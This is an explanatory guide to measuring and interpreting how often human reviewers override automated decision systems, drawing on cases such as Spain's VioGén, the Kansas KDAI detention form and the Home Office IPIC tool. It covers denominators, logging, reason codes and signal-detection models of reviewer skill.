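# Monitoring how often people override automated decisions, and deciding when to investigate

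## What an override rate is and why it is watched

Many organisations have software recommend a decision about a person (grant the loan, detain the youth, flag the claim) and have an employee accept or change the recommendation before it takes effect. The override rate is the share of recommendations that employees change. Managers and regulators watch it to judge how well both the software and the human check on it are working. The rate is ambiguous because opposite causes can produce the same figure.

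Police in most of Spain, for example, use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer another attack. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid on 11 January 2022 after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén placed her at "low risk", the second-lowest of five levels. The police accepted the score, and Hemid went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

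The police could have overridden the algorithm's rating, because officers can raise a case's risk level by hand, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). The level affects how soon police follow up. An officer contacts a woman at "medium" risk again within 30 days and a woman at "high" risk within a week, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

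### Basic terms

VioGén is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases using a statistical model, machine learning or fixed rules. The officer is the reviewer, the person who can accept or change the recommendation before it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's recommendation. An upward override changes the outcome to a more severe one than the system recommended, as the officer would have done by raising Hemid's risk level from low to high. A downward override changes the outcome to a more lenient one.

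The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a reviewer was free to change, over a stated period. Reviewers with formal authority to change a recommendation are not always free to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, and client advisors had formal authority to change the category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where a manager prohibited them, the recommendations do not belong in the denominator, because a rate near zero would result from the manager's order and could not be used to assess the algorithm.

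The period an override rate covers also matters. Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, which implies an override rate of about 5%. The Markup attributes the same 95% to a report by Eticas, an algorithm-auditing organisation that had only limited data on the system. The BBC attributes it to a 2014 study. If all three figures come from the same count, it is more than a decade old and cannot show whether officers now override scores more or less often than they did then.

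### Events that are not overrides

A successful appeal also changes an automated outcome, but only after the decision has been made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, separates "human involvement" during decision-making from "human intervention", a review that the affected person requests afterwards. A loan officer who grants a loan against the system's advice has overridden it. If the system refuses the loan by itself and a manager grants it after a complaint, the outcome has changed on appeal. The ICO regards frequent changes on appeal as a possible sign of a faulty system, so they are worth counting separately from overrides. However, appeals come only from people who know the procedure and dare to use it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) raises this limitation about judging any appeals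 process by its volume.

A referral is a case that the system passes to a person because it cannot handle it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this handover and distinguishes it from error detection, where a person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. For example, a benefits system might find income records that conflict with the claimant's declaration and send the file to a caseworker without a recommendation. The caseworker has nothing to override, so the file belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the override rate.

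Switching the system off also differs from an override, because it determines what happens in every future case. Gaube and colleagues list halting a process separately from correcting an output. A run of overrides may well lead an organisation to switch a system off, but the shutdown itself is not counted as an override.

Some events are easy to mistake for overrides. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes issues restraining orders for women whom VioGén has rated at negligible or low risk. She is deciding a separate matter, for which the score is one of several factors, and her order does not change the risk level that the police accepted, so it should not be recorded as an override of VioGén.

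### Four readings of the same figure

A high override rate can mean that the system is poor or that reviewers distrust it needlessly, while a low rate can mean that the system is good or that reviewers do not check its recommendations. In an invented example, four offices each handle 1,000 recommendations a month and choose between only two outcomes, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a correct one always produces an error.

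| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system, careful reviewers | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 80 |
| Good system, distrustful reviewers | 20 | 16 | 184 | 20% | 188 |
| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 16 | 14 | 3% | 18 |
| Poor system, reviewers who rarely check | 200 | 26 | 4 | 3% | 178 |

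Offices with the same override rate can have very different results. At a rate of 20%, careful reviewers reduce errors from 200 to 80, while distrustful reviewers increase them from 20 to 188. At 3%, one office is working very well, while the other lets 174 wrong recommendations through.

Three other measures distinguish these offices. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, which is 80% in the first three offices and 13% in the last. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they override, which is about 19% among the distrustful reviewers and 5% or less elsewhere. Override precision is the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong. High precision can make poor reviewing look good. The reviewers who rarely check have the highest precision, 87%, because they override only when an error is obvious. Calculating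 any of these measures requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which a log of overrides does not show.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an example of an override rate that was low because staff were not checking decisions. The scheme compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. If staff had had time to examine each discrepancy and authority to cancel the notices, they would probably have cancelled a great many, and the override rate would have been high because the system was poor.

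*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of needless distrust. According to the paper, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A workforce that habitually rejects correct outputs will have a high override rate.

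VioGén's defenders see its low override rate as a sign of a good system. Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, told the BBC that the system usually calculates risk adequately. Spain's interior ministry also credits it with helping to reduce violence, and according to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007. That fall reflects the whole programme, including patrols and shelters, so it is weak evidence that accepting individual scores 95% of the time is justified.

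However, about 14% of the women whom VioGén put at low risk later reported further harm, according to ministry figures in The New York Times. Some of those scores may have been reasonable given what the police knew, since low risk does not mean no risk. But in Hemid's case, neighbours told the newspaper that nobody had interviewed them, and nobody had interviewed staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. There may have been grounds for an override that the questionnaire missed. The EDPS says the 95% may reflect trust in the tool or a lack of independent judgement. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers yet on how officers use the tool.

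In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. They left out studies that recorded only how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer, because agreement alone does not show whether the person was right to agree. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

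Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to a preference for mental shortcuts, overlooked signs of error and a belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own. It affects experts too. In a 2023 experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

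Automation bias takes two forms, and only one can affect the override rate. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, so an override that should be in the log is missing. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alert. If a system flags only suspicious cases, the ones it misses produce no recommendation to override, so the rate doesn't include them.

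A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An office's reviewers can therefore become less careful with little change in its low override rate. If the careful reviewers of the good system in the table stopped catching any errors but kept making their 14 mistaken overrides, the rate would fall only from 3% to 1.4%.

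Working conditions, as well as psychology, can lead people to stop checking. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise or authority to disagree. Checking everything also takes a lot of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

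The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated recommendations in favour of one's own judgement even when the system is more reliable. Researchers have long paired it with over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pairing to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 classed over-reliance as "misuse" of automation and under-reliance as "disuse". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015.

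Kahn and colleagues tried to measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Their experiment included 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, the public in about 45% of trials and the cadets in about 44%.

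That second pair of figures probably overstates aversion. Participants counted as following the advice only if they switched to it, but the total seems to include rounds in which they agreed with the algorithm from the start, because the public's 1,592 trials are about as many as the design would yield for all the easier rounds with AI advice. Workplace logs have a related weakness, since they can't be used to distinguish deference from independent agreement unless reviewers record a view before they see the recommendation.

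### Where the practice came from, and its steps

Organizations were counting overrides before the present interest in AI. Lenders that scored applicants tracked the loans their officers granted below the cut-off score or refused above it. Prison and detention services that let staff depart from the result of a points-based classification form tracked those departures, and hospitals counted how often doctors dismissed automatic warnings about a prescription.

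The practice has since spread through rules on human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. An organisation subject to such a rule needs evidence that its reviewers actually assess the system's outputs. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the view of the ICO, the UK regulator, that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The level of scrutiny can vary even within one process. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's profile but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading correction rates together with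 reviews of individual cases, since frequent correction is not in itself good oversight.

Monitoring starts with counting overrides. The organisation then sets an expected range, the lower and upper override rates it regards as normal. It does this in advance so that people are less tempted to explain away a surprising figure. Next it looks for a signal, a result outside what chance would usually produce if the expected rate still held. In an office with 40 recommendations a month, one extra override moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so most changes there are due to chance.

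A signal does not always justify an investigation, because with a very large caseload even a trivial shift will be distinguishable from chance. The organisation must judge whether the shift is a material deviation, meaning a departure from the expected range that is important enough to investigate. If it is, investigators look for the cause in the system, the reviewers or the case mix, which is the composition of the period's cases by difficulty, type or group. They may add seeded test cases, whose recommendations they know to be wrong, to the real ones. They may also order a blind re-review, in which a second person decides the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The organisation then records what it found, corrects the cause and, if the old expected range no longer fits, sets a new one.

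## Recording and counting overrides

Staff at juvenile intake centres in Kansas use a points-based form, the Kansas Detention Assessment Instrument (KDAI), to help decide whether a young person should wait for a court hearing in detention or at home. The recommendation is detention for a score of 14 or more, release with restrictions or an alternative placement for 8 to 13, and release without restrictions for 7 or less. Staff can depart from the recommendation if a court approves. The Crime and Justice Institute's *Kansas Detention Assessment Instrument Validation Report* (2024) calls these departures overrides.

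Sedgwick County's *2021 KDAI Override Report* lists 70 overrides in 830 assessments, or 8%. It also gives a rate of 11%, which excludes 207 assessments of youths whom staff had to detain regardless of their score. Both rates are calculated correctly, but only the 11% rate fits the definition of an override rate.

### Which cases belong in the denominator

The 207 are "special detention cases". They include youths arrested on a warrant in which a judge has ordered detention, and documented gang members accused of a felony against a person. Staff still fill in the rest of the form, so these cases have scores and count towards the total of 830, but nobody at the intake centre is free to act on those scores. The denominator is therefore 830 − 207 = 623, and the rate is 70 ÷ 623, or 11.2%.

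The direction of the overrides supports this choice. All 70 moved a youth to a more severe outcome. The 207 special detention cases already had the most severe outcome available, so none of the overrides can have come from them.

The KDAI scoring guide lets staff use an override to release an out-of-state runaway to a parent within the first 24 hours, so staff may have had a choice in a few of the 207 cases. An organisation with many such exceptions should record whether the reviewer had a choice in each case, since this will not always be clear from the type of case.

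The choice of denominator can also change how one month compares with another, as the county's own monthly figures show.

| Period in 2021 | Assessments | Mandatory detention | Overrides | Rate, all assessments | Rate, mandatory cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 67 | 22 | 4 | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| July | 64 | 14 | 9 | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| November | 88 | 15 | 6 | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Whole year | 830 | 207 | 70 | 8.4% | 11.2% |

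March's override rate is lower than November's across all assessments but higher when mandatory cases are excluded, because a third of March's cases were mandatory, compared with only 17% of November's. The rate across all assessments would fall whenever police brought in more youths on detention warrants, even if staff treated everyone else exactly as before.

Upward overrides arguably need an even narrower denominator. The form already recommended detention for youths who scored 14 or more, so staff could override those recommendations only downwards. Sedgwick County did not publish how many youths scored that high. If any did, the upward rate among the remaining youths was above 11%. The number would also help interpret the county's statement that it had no downward overrides in 2021. That would be unremarkable if the form had recommended detention for five youths, but if it had done so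 for 200, it would suggest that staff rarely questioned those recommendations.

Reporting the share of cases with no recorded outcome beside the override rate is safer than counting those cases as accepted. When the Crime and Justice Institute assembled statewide records for 2017 to 2023, it found no final placement for 824 of the 3,761 youths who had a score, or 22%. Among the 1,303 youths it could confirm were released before their hearing, staff had followed the recommendation for 86% and overridden it for 8%. The records didn't show which they had done for the other 6%, so the true override rate for that group could be anywhere from 8% to 14%.

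That 8% matches Sedgwick County's 8% only by coincidence. The institute was studying how released youths behaved, so it excluded everyone who ended up in detention, which left out every override into detention. At least 60 of Sedgwick County's 70 overrides were into detention.

Some systems also produce recommendations that no reviewer considers. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to suggest the next immigration action for staff to consider. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom-of-information dispute about the tool, quotes the Home Office's explanation that managers can filter the results and that staff receive them in order of priority and accept or reject each one. Suppose such a tool listed 10,000 cases in a month, and officials reviewed 2,000 of them and rejected 200 recommendations. The override rate would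 be 10%. Dividing by the full list would give 2%, but that would include 8,000 recommendations nobody reviewed.

### What counts as a change

A reviewer can sometimes get a different outcome without overriding the recommendation, by changing the information it is based on. In Kansas, for example, a youth scores 12 points for being accused of a lower-level felony against a person and 2 points for an earlier felony adjudication, the juvenile equivalent of a conviction. With a total of 14, the recommendation is detention. If the intake worker ticks the box for a responsible adult who will supervise the youth, the score drops to 13 and the recommendation becomes release with restrictions. The worker may well be right about the adult, but a worker who simply disagreed with detention could tick the same box, and the case would be recorded as one in which staff followed the recommendation.

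The log should keep the first recommendation when someone edits an input and reruns the system, so that the organisation can count these cases as input corrections and check whether they rise as overrides fall. A score change that does not affect the outcome, such as from 3 to 5 on the KDAI, is not an override either. It may not be deliberate, since the Crime and Justice Institute found youths whose total score did not equal the sum of their section scores.

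When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, the organisation has to decide whether partial changes count as overrides. Kansas staff must complete the override section for any move between the three levels, so a move from detention to release with restrictions is an override. Changes within a level do not count, even though the middle level ranges from a curfew to a stay in an emergency shelter. Sums of money have no natural levels. If a lender's staff refuse six of 100 loans that the system would have granted and reduce nine others, the override rate is 6% if reductions don't count and 15% if they do. It is better to log every change and its size, because an analyst can later apply a threshold and test whether the conclusion depends on it.

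The Home Office told the ICO that an official who accepts a recommendation in IPIC must still enter the action in a separate casework system before it happens. A count of rejections would miss cases where an official accepts a recommendation and then decides not to follow it.

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what an IPIC recommendation is. The Home Office says that the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise, and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained some of the tool's user guides, says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme. Both may be describing the same thing, since a prompt to consider deporting someone both sets a priority and suggests an action. The distinction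 matters for counting overrides because rejecting a prompt may mean only that the action is unsuitable for now, whereas rejecting a proposed deportation is a decision about the person.

An organisation can identify overrides by comparing the recommended outcome with the final one, or by having staff tick a box. The comparison is more reliable. In Kansas, staff answer yes or no to whether the placement will follow the recommendation. The Crime and Justice Institute found records with low scores where staff had answered "yes" even though the recommendation was release and the final placement was detention. Some may have been special detention cases in which the low score still generated a recommendation of release, and others may have been typing errors. Comparing the two outcomes would at least bring these records to someone's attention.

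The override count also depends on when it is taken. According to Privacy International, Home Office officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. A same-day count would include some rejections that later become acceptances, so it would tend to be higher than a count of the same cases taken a month later. Counting each case once, when the decision takes effect, avoids this.

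### Splitting the rate

An organisation should report at least separate rates for upward and downward overrides. An overall rate of 8% might consist entirely of upward overrides, which would mean that reviewers consistently think the system is too lenient. It might also consist of 4% in each direction, in which case reviewers may be correcting errors of both kinds or disagreeing with one another.

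Override rates also need to be split by system version. Kansas replaced an earlier detention instrument with the KDAI in 2017, so a series spanning the change would mix overrides of two different instruments. A software supplier may update a model several times a year, sometimes in the middle of a reporting period. Splitting by team matters where local practice differs. Kansas counties do not all administer the KDAI in the same way, and each judicial district is supposed to have its own process for approving overrides, so a statewide rate would combine overrides made under different rules.

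Comparing override rates between affected groups requires the total number of decisions for each group. Of the 70 youths in Sedgwick County's count, 49 (70%) were Black. The county did not publish the number of assessments by race, so this figure could be consistent with equal treatment or with a large disparity. If Black youths accounted for 70% of the 623 assessments that staff could change, their override rate was the same as everyone else's. If they accounted for 35%, their rate was about 22% and everyone else's was about 5%.

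Poor data can rule out such comparisons. In the Crime and Justice Institute's sample, 63% of records had no information on ethnicity. Small errors also matter more when the data is split into groups. Sedgwick County reports six overrides for girls, but the reasons it lists add up to seven. That one-case discrepancy could change the girls' rate by a sixth, but it would hardly affect the overall rate, where it is one case in 70. Smaller groups also make it harder to tell a real difference from chance.

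### What to put in the log

The log should have an entry for every recommendation, including those that reviewers accept. A log of overrides alone lacks the total needed to calculate an override rate, and it has no information about how reviewers handled the recommendations they accepted.

| Field | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer had a choice | Does the case belong in the denominator? |
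| Recommendation, as first produced | Did the reviewer change it, and in which direction? |
| System version | Did the rate move when the software changed? |
| Information shown | Could the reviewer have spotted a mistake? |
| Final decision | How large was the change, and was it an improvement? |
| Reason | What did the reviewer think was wrong? |
| Reviewer | Do a few people account for most of the overrides? |
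| Approver | Do supervisors turn down changes that reviewers propose? |
| Time spent | Did the reviewer have time to check? |

On the Kansas form, staff record the recommendation, the final placement, the reason, the databases and people they consulted, and the names and titles of whoever proposed the override and whoever approved it. They enter the date of the assessment but not how long it took.

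Recording the proposer and the approver separately is useful because when the court refuses a proposed change, the recommendation stands and the case looks the same as one in which nobody objected. An office's override rate may be low because staff are inattentive, or because supervisors refuse the changes that attentive staff propose.

Recording who reviewed each case also makes it possible to check whether the reviewer was trained and had the authority to override, both of which are part of the EDPS's definition of a human operator. The denominator of the override rate excludes cases handled by staff without that authority, as well as cases where a manager prohibits overrides.

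"Information shown" means what was on the screen at the time, which may be less than the organisation held. A reviewer who saw only a score could not have noticed that the system had used an old address. Investigators need a copy of the screen or a list of its contents, because the underlying record may have changed since. Time spent is the weakest of these measures, because a case can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch, and an experienced reviewer may need only a minute. Very short times are still informative, since a reviewer who spent five seconds on a ten-page file cannot have read it.

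### Reason codes

Most organisations that record reasons for overrides use a fixed list of codes and a box for free text. The codes make reasons easy to count, and the free text records details that the list does not cover. On the Kansas form, staff tick one category, such as "victim resides in the home" or "no available parent, guardian or another appropriate adult", and then write a narrative. Under the guide, staff may not use two of the codes to justify detention, including the one for a parent's refusal to take custody. Software could enforce a rule like this when staff enter the code.

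Sedgwick County's breakdown shows how useful good reason codes can be. Firearms were the reason for 60 of the 70 overrides, or 86%. Four more involved a type of warrant, four involved youths who had failed on an earlier release with conditions, and two fell under "other circumstances". Gun possession scores only 8 points on the KDAI, and detention requires 14. Most of the county's overrides therefore seem to reflect a general disagreement with how the form scores guns, rather than separate judgements about each youth. If a local policy tells staff to seek detention for every youth found with a gun, most of the override rate reflects that policy, and only the other ten overrides can be used to judge how staff use their discretion.

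The state's July 2017 list has no code for firearms. An intake worker using it would have had to tick "other" and write in the reason, unless another code, such as the one for gang-related offences, also applied. The county's most important finding would then have been scattered across dozens of handwritten notes. Someone could read 70 notes in an afternoon, but a bank or benefits agency with 70,000 would probably report that most of its overrides were for "other" reasons, without learning what those reasons were.

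A large "other" category usually means that the list of codes no longer covers the reasons staff have for overrides, although it can also mean that staff are choosing the quickest option. Reading a sample of the notes will show which. If the same reason keeps appearing, the organisation should give it its own code and record the date of the change, so that nobody mistakes the new code for a new problem. Limiting staff to one code also loses information. If a worker overrides a decision because a youth has a gun and no parent at home, the tally will include only the reason the worker thought decisive.

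### How the interface moves the rate

According to Privacy International, Home Office officials have to explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation but not why they accept one. The organisation argues that officials with targets and backlogs will be tempted to approve recommendations without scrutiny, because rejecting them takes more work.

The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. These statements weigh against the report about reasons but do not contradict it. A department can encourage rejections while its software makes each one slower, and staff without a rejection target may still be under pressure to get through cases quickly. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding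 whether the department could withhold documents and did not test how officials behave. The report about reasons therefore rests on Privacy International's reading of the user guides, which is good evidence of how the tool works but does not show how many rejections the extra step prevents.

The Kansas form has the same imbalance. An intake worker who follows the recommendation only has to tick "yes". One who overrides it must enter the new placement, choose a category, write a narrative, name the person proposing the change and get the court's approval. The guide says the approvals are for accountability and consistency. There are good reasons for these requirements when the override would lock up a child who would otherwise have gone home, but they also apply when the worker wants to release a child.

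The effort needed to reject a recommendation could have a large effect on the override rate. Suppose a reviewer has strong doubts about four recommendations in every 100 and mild doubts about another six. If rejecting takes one click, she may reject all ten. If each rejection requires a paragraph and a supervisor's signature, she may reject only the four. The override rate would then fall from 10% to 4% with no change in the system's accuracy. The log should therefore record the version of the screen as well as the version of the model.

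If officials must give reasons only when they reject an automated decision, investigators will have no evidence of why officials accepted the others. Asking for a short reason in both cases would make accepting and rejecting take similar effort, but with thousands of cases a day, officials would soon start copying phrases. A compromise is to require reasons for all rejections and for a random sample of acceptances, chosen after the official has decided.

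### Logging and retention under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

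These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

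An organisation could comply with these articles and still be unable to calculate an override rate. Article 12 covers events in the system and, unlike the European Banking Authority's rules on documenting overrides, does not expressly require a record of the reviewer's final decision or reasons. It specifies the minimum that records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where they must include the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act may also not cover a points form like the KDAI, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

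Six months is a short time to keep records for monitoring. Sedgwick County's monthly rates ranged from 8% to 18% in 2021. An office that deleted its records after six months could not have compared July with January at the end of that year. Data protection law requires a justification for keeping detailed records about individuals for longer. An organisation can reduce the problem if it deletes the individual entries but keeps monthly totals, split by direction, version, team and group.

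## Working out the expected rate from system errors and reviewer skill

An organisation has to decide what override rate to expect before it can call any month's figure unusual. It is better to work this out from how often the system is wrong and how well reviewers can tell its wrong recommendations from its correct ones. Last year's average is easier to use, but if reviewers missed most errors last year, it would make that look normal.

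### The formula

The expected override rate, r, is

r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false override rate. Multiplying e by d gives the share of all recommendations that are wrong and that reviewers override. The other recommendations, 1 − e, are correct, and multiplying them by f gives the share that reviewers override by mistake. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to predict how many people will test positive for a disease when the test is imperfect.

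Suppose a benefits office launches a system that is wrong in 10% of cases. Its reviewers override 62% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. The expected override rate is 0.10 × 0.62 + 0.90 × 0.02, which is 6.2% + 1.8%, or 8%. If each case has only two possible outcomes, 5.6% of final decisions are wrong. Reviewers accept a wrong recommendation in 3.8% of cases and override a correct one in 1.8%.

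A year later, the system is wrong twice as often, but reviewers now have heavier caseloads and catch only 32% of its mistakes, so the override rate is still 8%.

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e) | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate (d) | 62% | 32% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate (r) | 8% | 8% |
| Override precision | 77.5% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 5.6% | 15.2% |
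| Wrong decisions among accepted cases | 4.1% | 14.8% |

Wrong decisions have almost tripled, but a manager who watched only the override rate would see no change. If reviewers had kept their original skill, the rate would have risen to 14%. Auditing the overrides would not reveal the problem either, because precision has improved slightly. The extra mistakes are in the cases that reviewers accepted. An audit of 100 accepted cases would find about four wrong decisions at launch and about 15 a year later.

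The two changes could easily happen at the same time. If claimants' finances become more complicated, for example, the system may make more mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to spot.

A manager might try to estimate the system's error rate from the override rate by rearranging the formula to e = (r − f) ÷ (d − f), which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Using the launch values of d and f a year later would give 10%, half the true error rate. The estimate is also unstable when d and f are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). A one-point change in the override rate changes the estimate by 1.7 points when the detection rate is 62%, but by 12.5 points when the detection rate is 10%.

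### When overrides reduce errors

Without reviewers, the share of wrong decisions would be e. Overrides lower that share by e·d and raise it by (1 − e)·f, so they reduce errors overall only when e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, or equivalently, when override precision is above 50%. The benefits office meets this condition at launch, when e·d is 6.2% and (1 − e)·f is 1.8%.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. If reviewers override 2% of correct recommendations and the system is wrong less than about 2% of the time, they add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every mistake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports a similar effect when AI models label rule-breaking content, with false positives dominating the count when violations are rare.

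Experiments suggest that people often fail this test. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, people's own answer differed from correct advice, and they switched to the advice only 34% of the time. In another 13%, their own answer was correct and the advice was wrong, and they kept their answer 80% of the time. Overrides therefore corrected about 10% of all cases and introduced errors in about 14%, so on average people would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all the advice. This is a rough calculation from pooled averages, and many of the participants were paid online volunteers with no training in the task. An office's own staff may do better, but the office should not assume that their overrides help.

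With more than two possible outcomes, a reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose the wrong alternative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion chose the right answer 28.9% of the time, on questions selected because the AI's answers were uncertain. If the benefits office's reviewers had the same success rate, their overrides at launch would correct 1.8% of decisions and make another 1.8% wrong, for no net gain.

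The condition also changes when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose a lender loses £4,000 on a loan that goes bad and £1,000 in profit when it refuses a good borrower. An upward override refuses a loan that the system would have granted. It saves £4,000 if the system was wrong and loses £1,000 if the system was right, so upward overrides save money overall when their precision is above 20%. A downward override grants a loan that the system would have refused. It gains £1,000 if the system was wrong and loses £4,000 if the system was right, so downward overrides need a precision above 80%. A lender with 77.5% precision in both directions would gain from upward overrides and lose slightly from downward ones. More generally, the value of the errors removed has to exceed the cost of the errors added, and the organisation has to check this separately for each direction. This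 example leaves out the cost to a good borrower of being refused, which would lower the precision that downward overrides need.

### Ability and willingness to override

The detection rate and the false override rate usually move together, because a reviewer who overrides more readily catches more mistakes but also rejects more correct recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, separates a reviewer's willingness to override from their ability to distinguish correct recommendations from mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight, where the "signal" is an inaccurate or unfair output.

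The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

threshold = −½ × [z(d) + z(f)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 62% becomes 0.31 and 2% becomes −2.05. A higher sensitivity means that the reviewer is better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. A higher threshold means that the reviewer needs more evidence before overriding. (Psychologists write sensitivity as d′, which is not the detection rate d.)

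At launch, the benefits office's reviewers have a sensitivity of 2.36 and a threshold of 0.87. A year later, their sensitivity is 1.59 and their threshold is 1.26, so they have become both less able to recognise mistakes and less willing to act. If they had only become less willing to act, their false override rate would have fallen from 2% to about 0.2% as detection fell to 32%. It stayed at 2%, so the manager should look for what has made mistakes harder to see, such as less time per case or less information on the screen.

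Telling reviewers to override more often would change only their threshold. If the office had done this at launch and raised detection from 62% to 80%, the false override rate would have risen to about 6.5%. The override rate would have been about 14%, and 7.8% of final decisions would have been wrong instead of 5.6%. Giving reviewers more time or better evidence could raise detection without raising the false override rate.

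The best threshold depends on the benefit or harm of each outcome, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that a person working with a classification system should use a different threshold for each answer the system can give. For example, the lender's reviewers should require stronger evidence to grant a loan the system refused than to refuse one it granted. In practice, reviewers may set their thresholds differently. Gaube and colleagues note that the downsides people expect from errors and interventions affect how they interpret warning signs, and for a busy reviewer the most obvious downside of an override may be the paperwork.

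The bell curve is a simplification, but it has predicted real results fairly well. Berger and colleagues used a signal detection model to predict which of two ways of combining people and AI would be more accurate. In one, people saw the AI's advice before making a final decision. In the other, a person and the AI decided independently, and a second person settled any disagreement. The model was right in 37 of 41 comparisons.

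### Estimating the three quantities before launch

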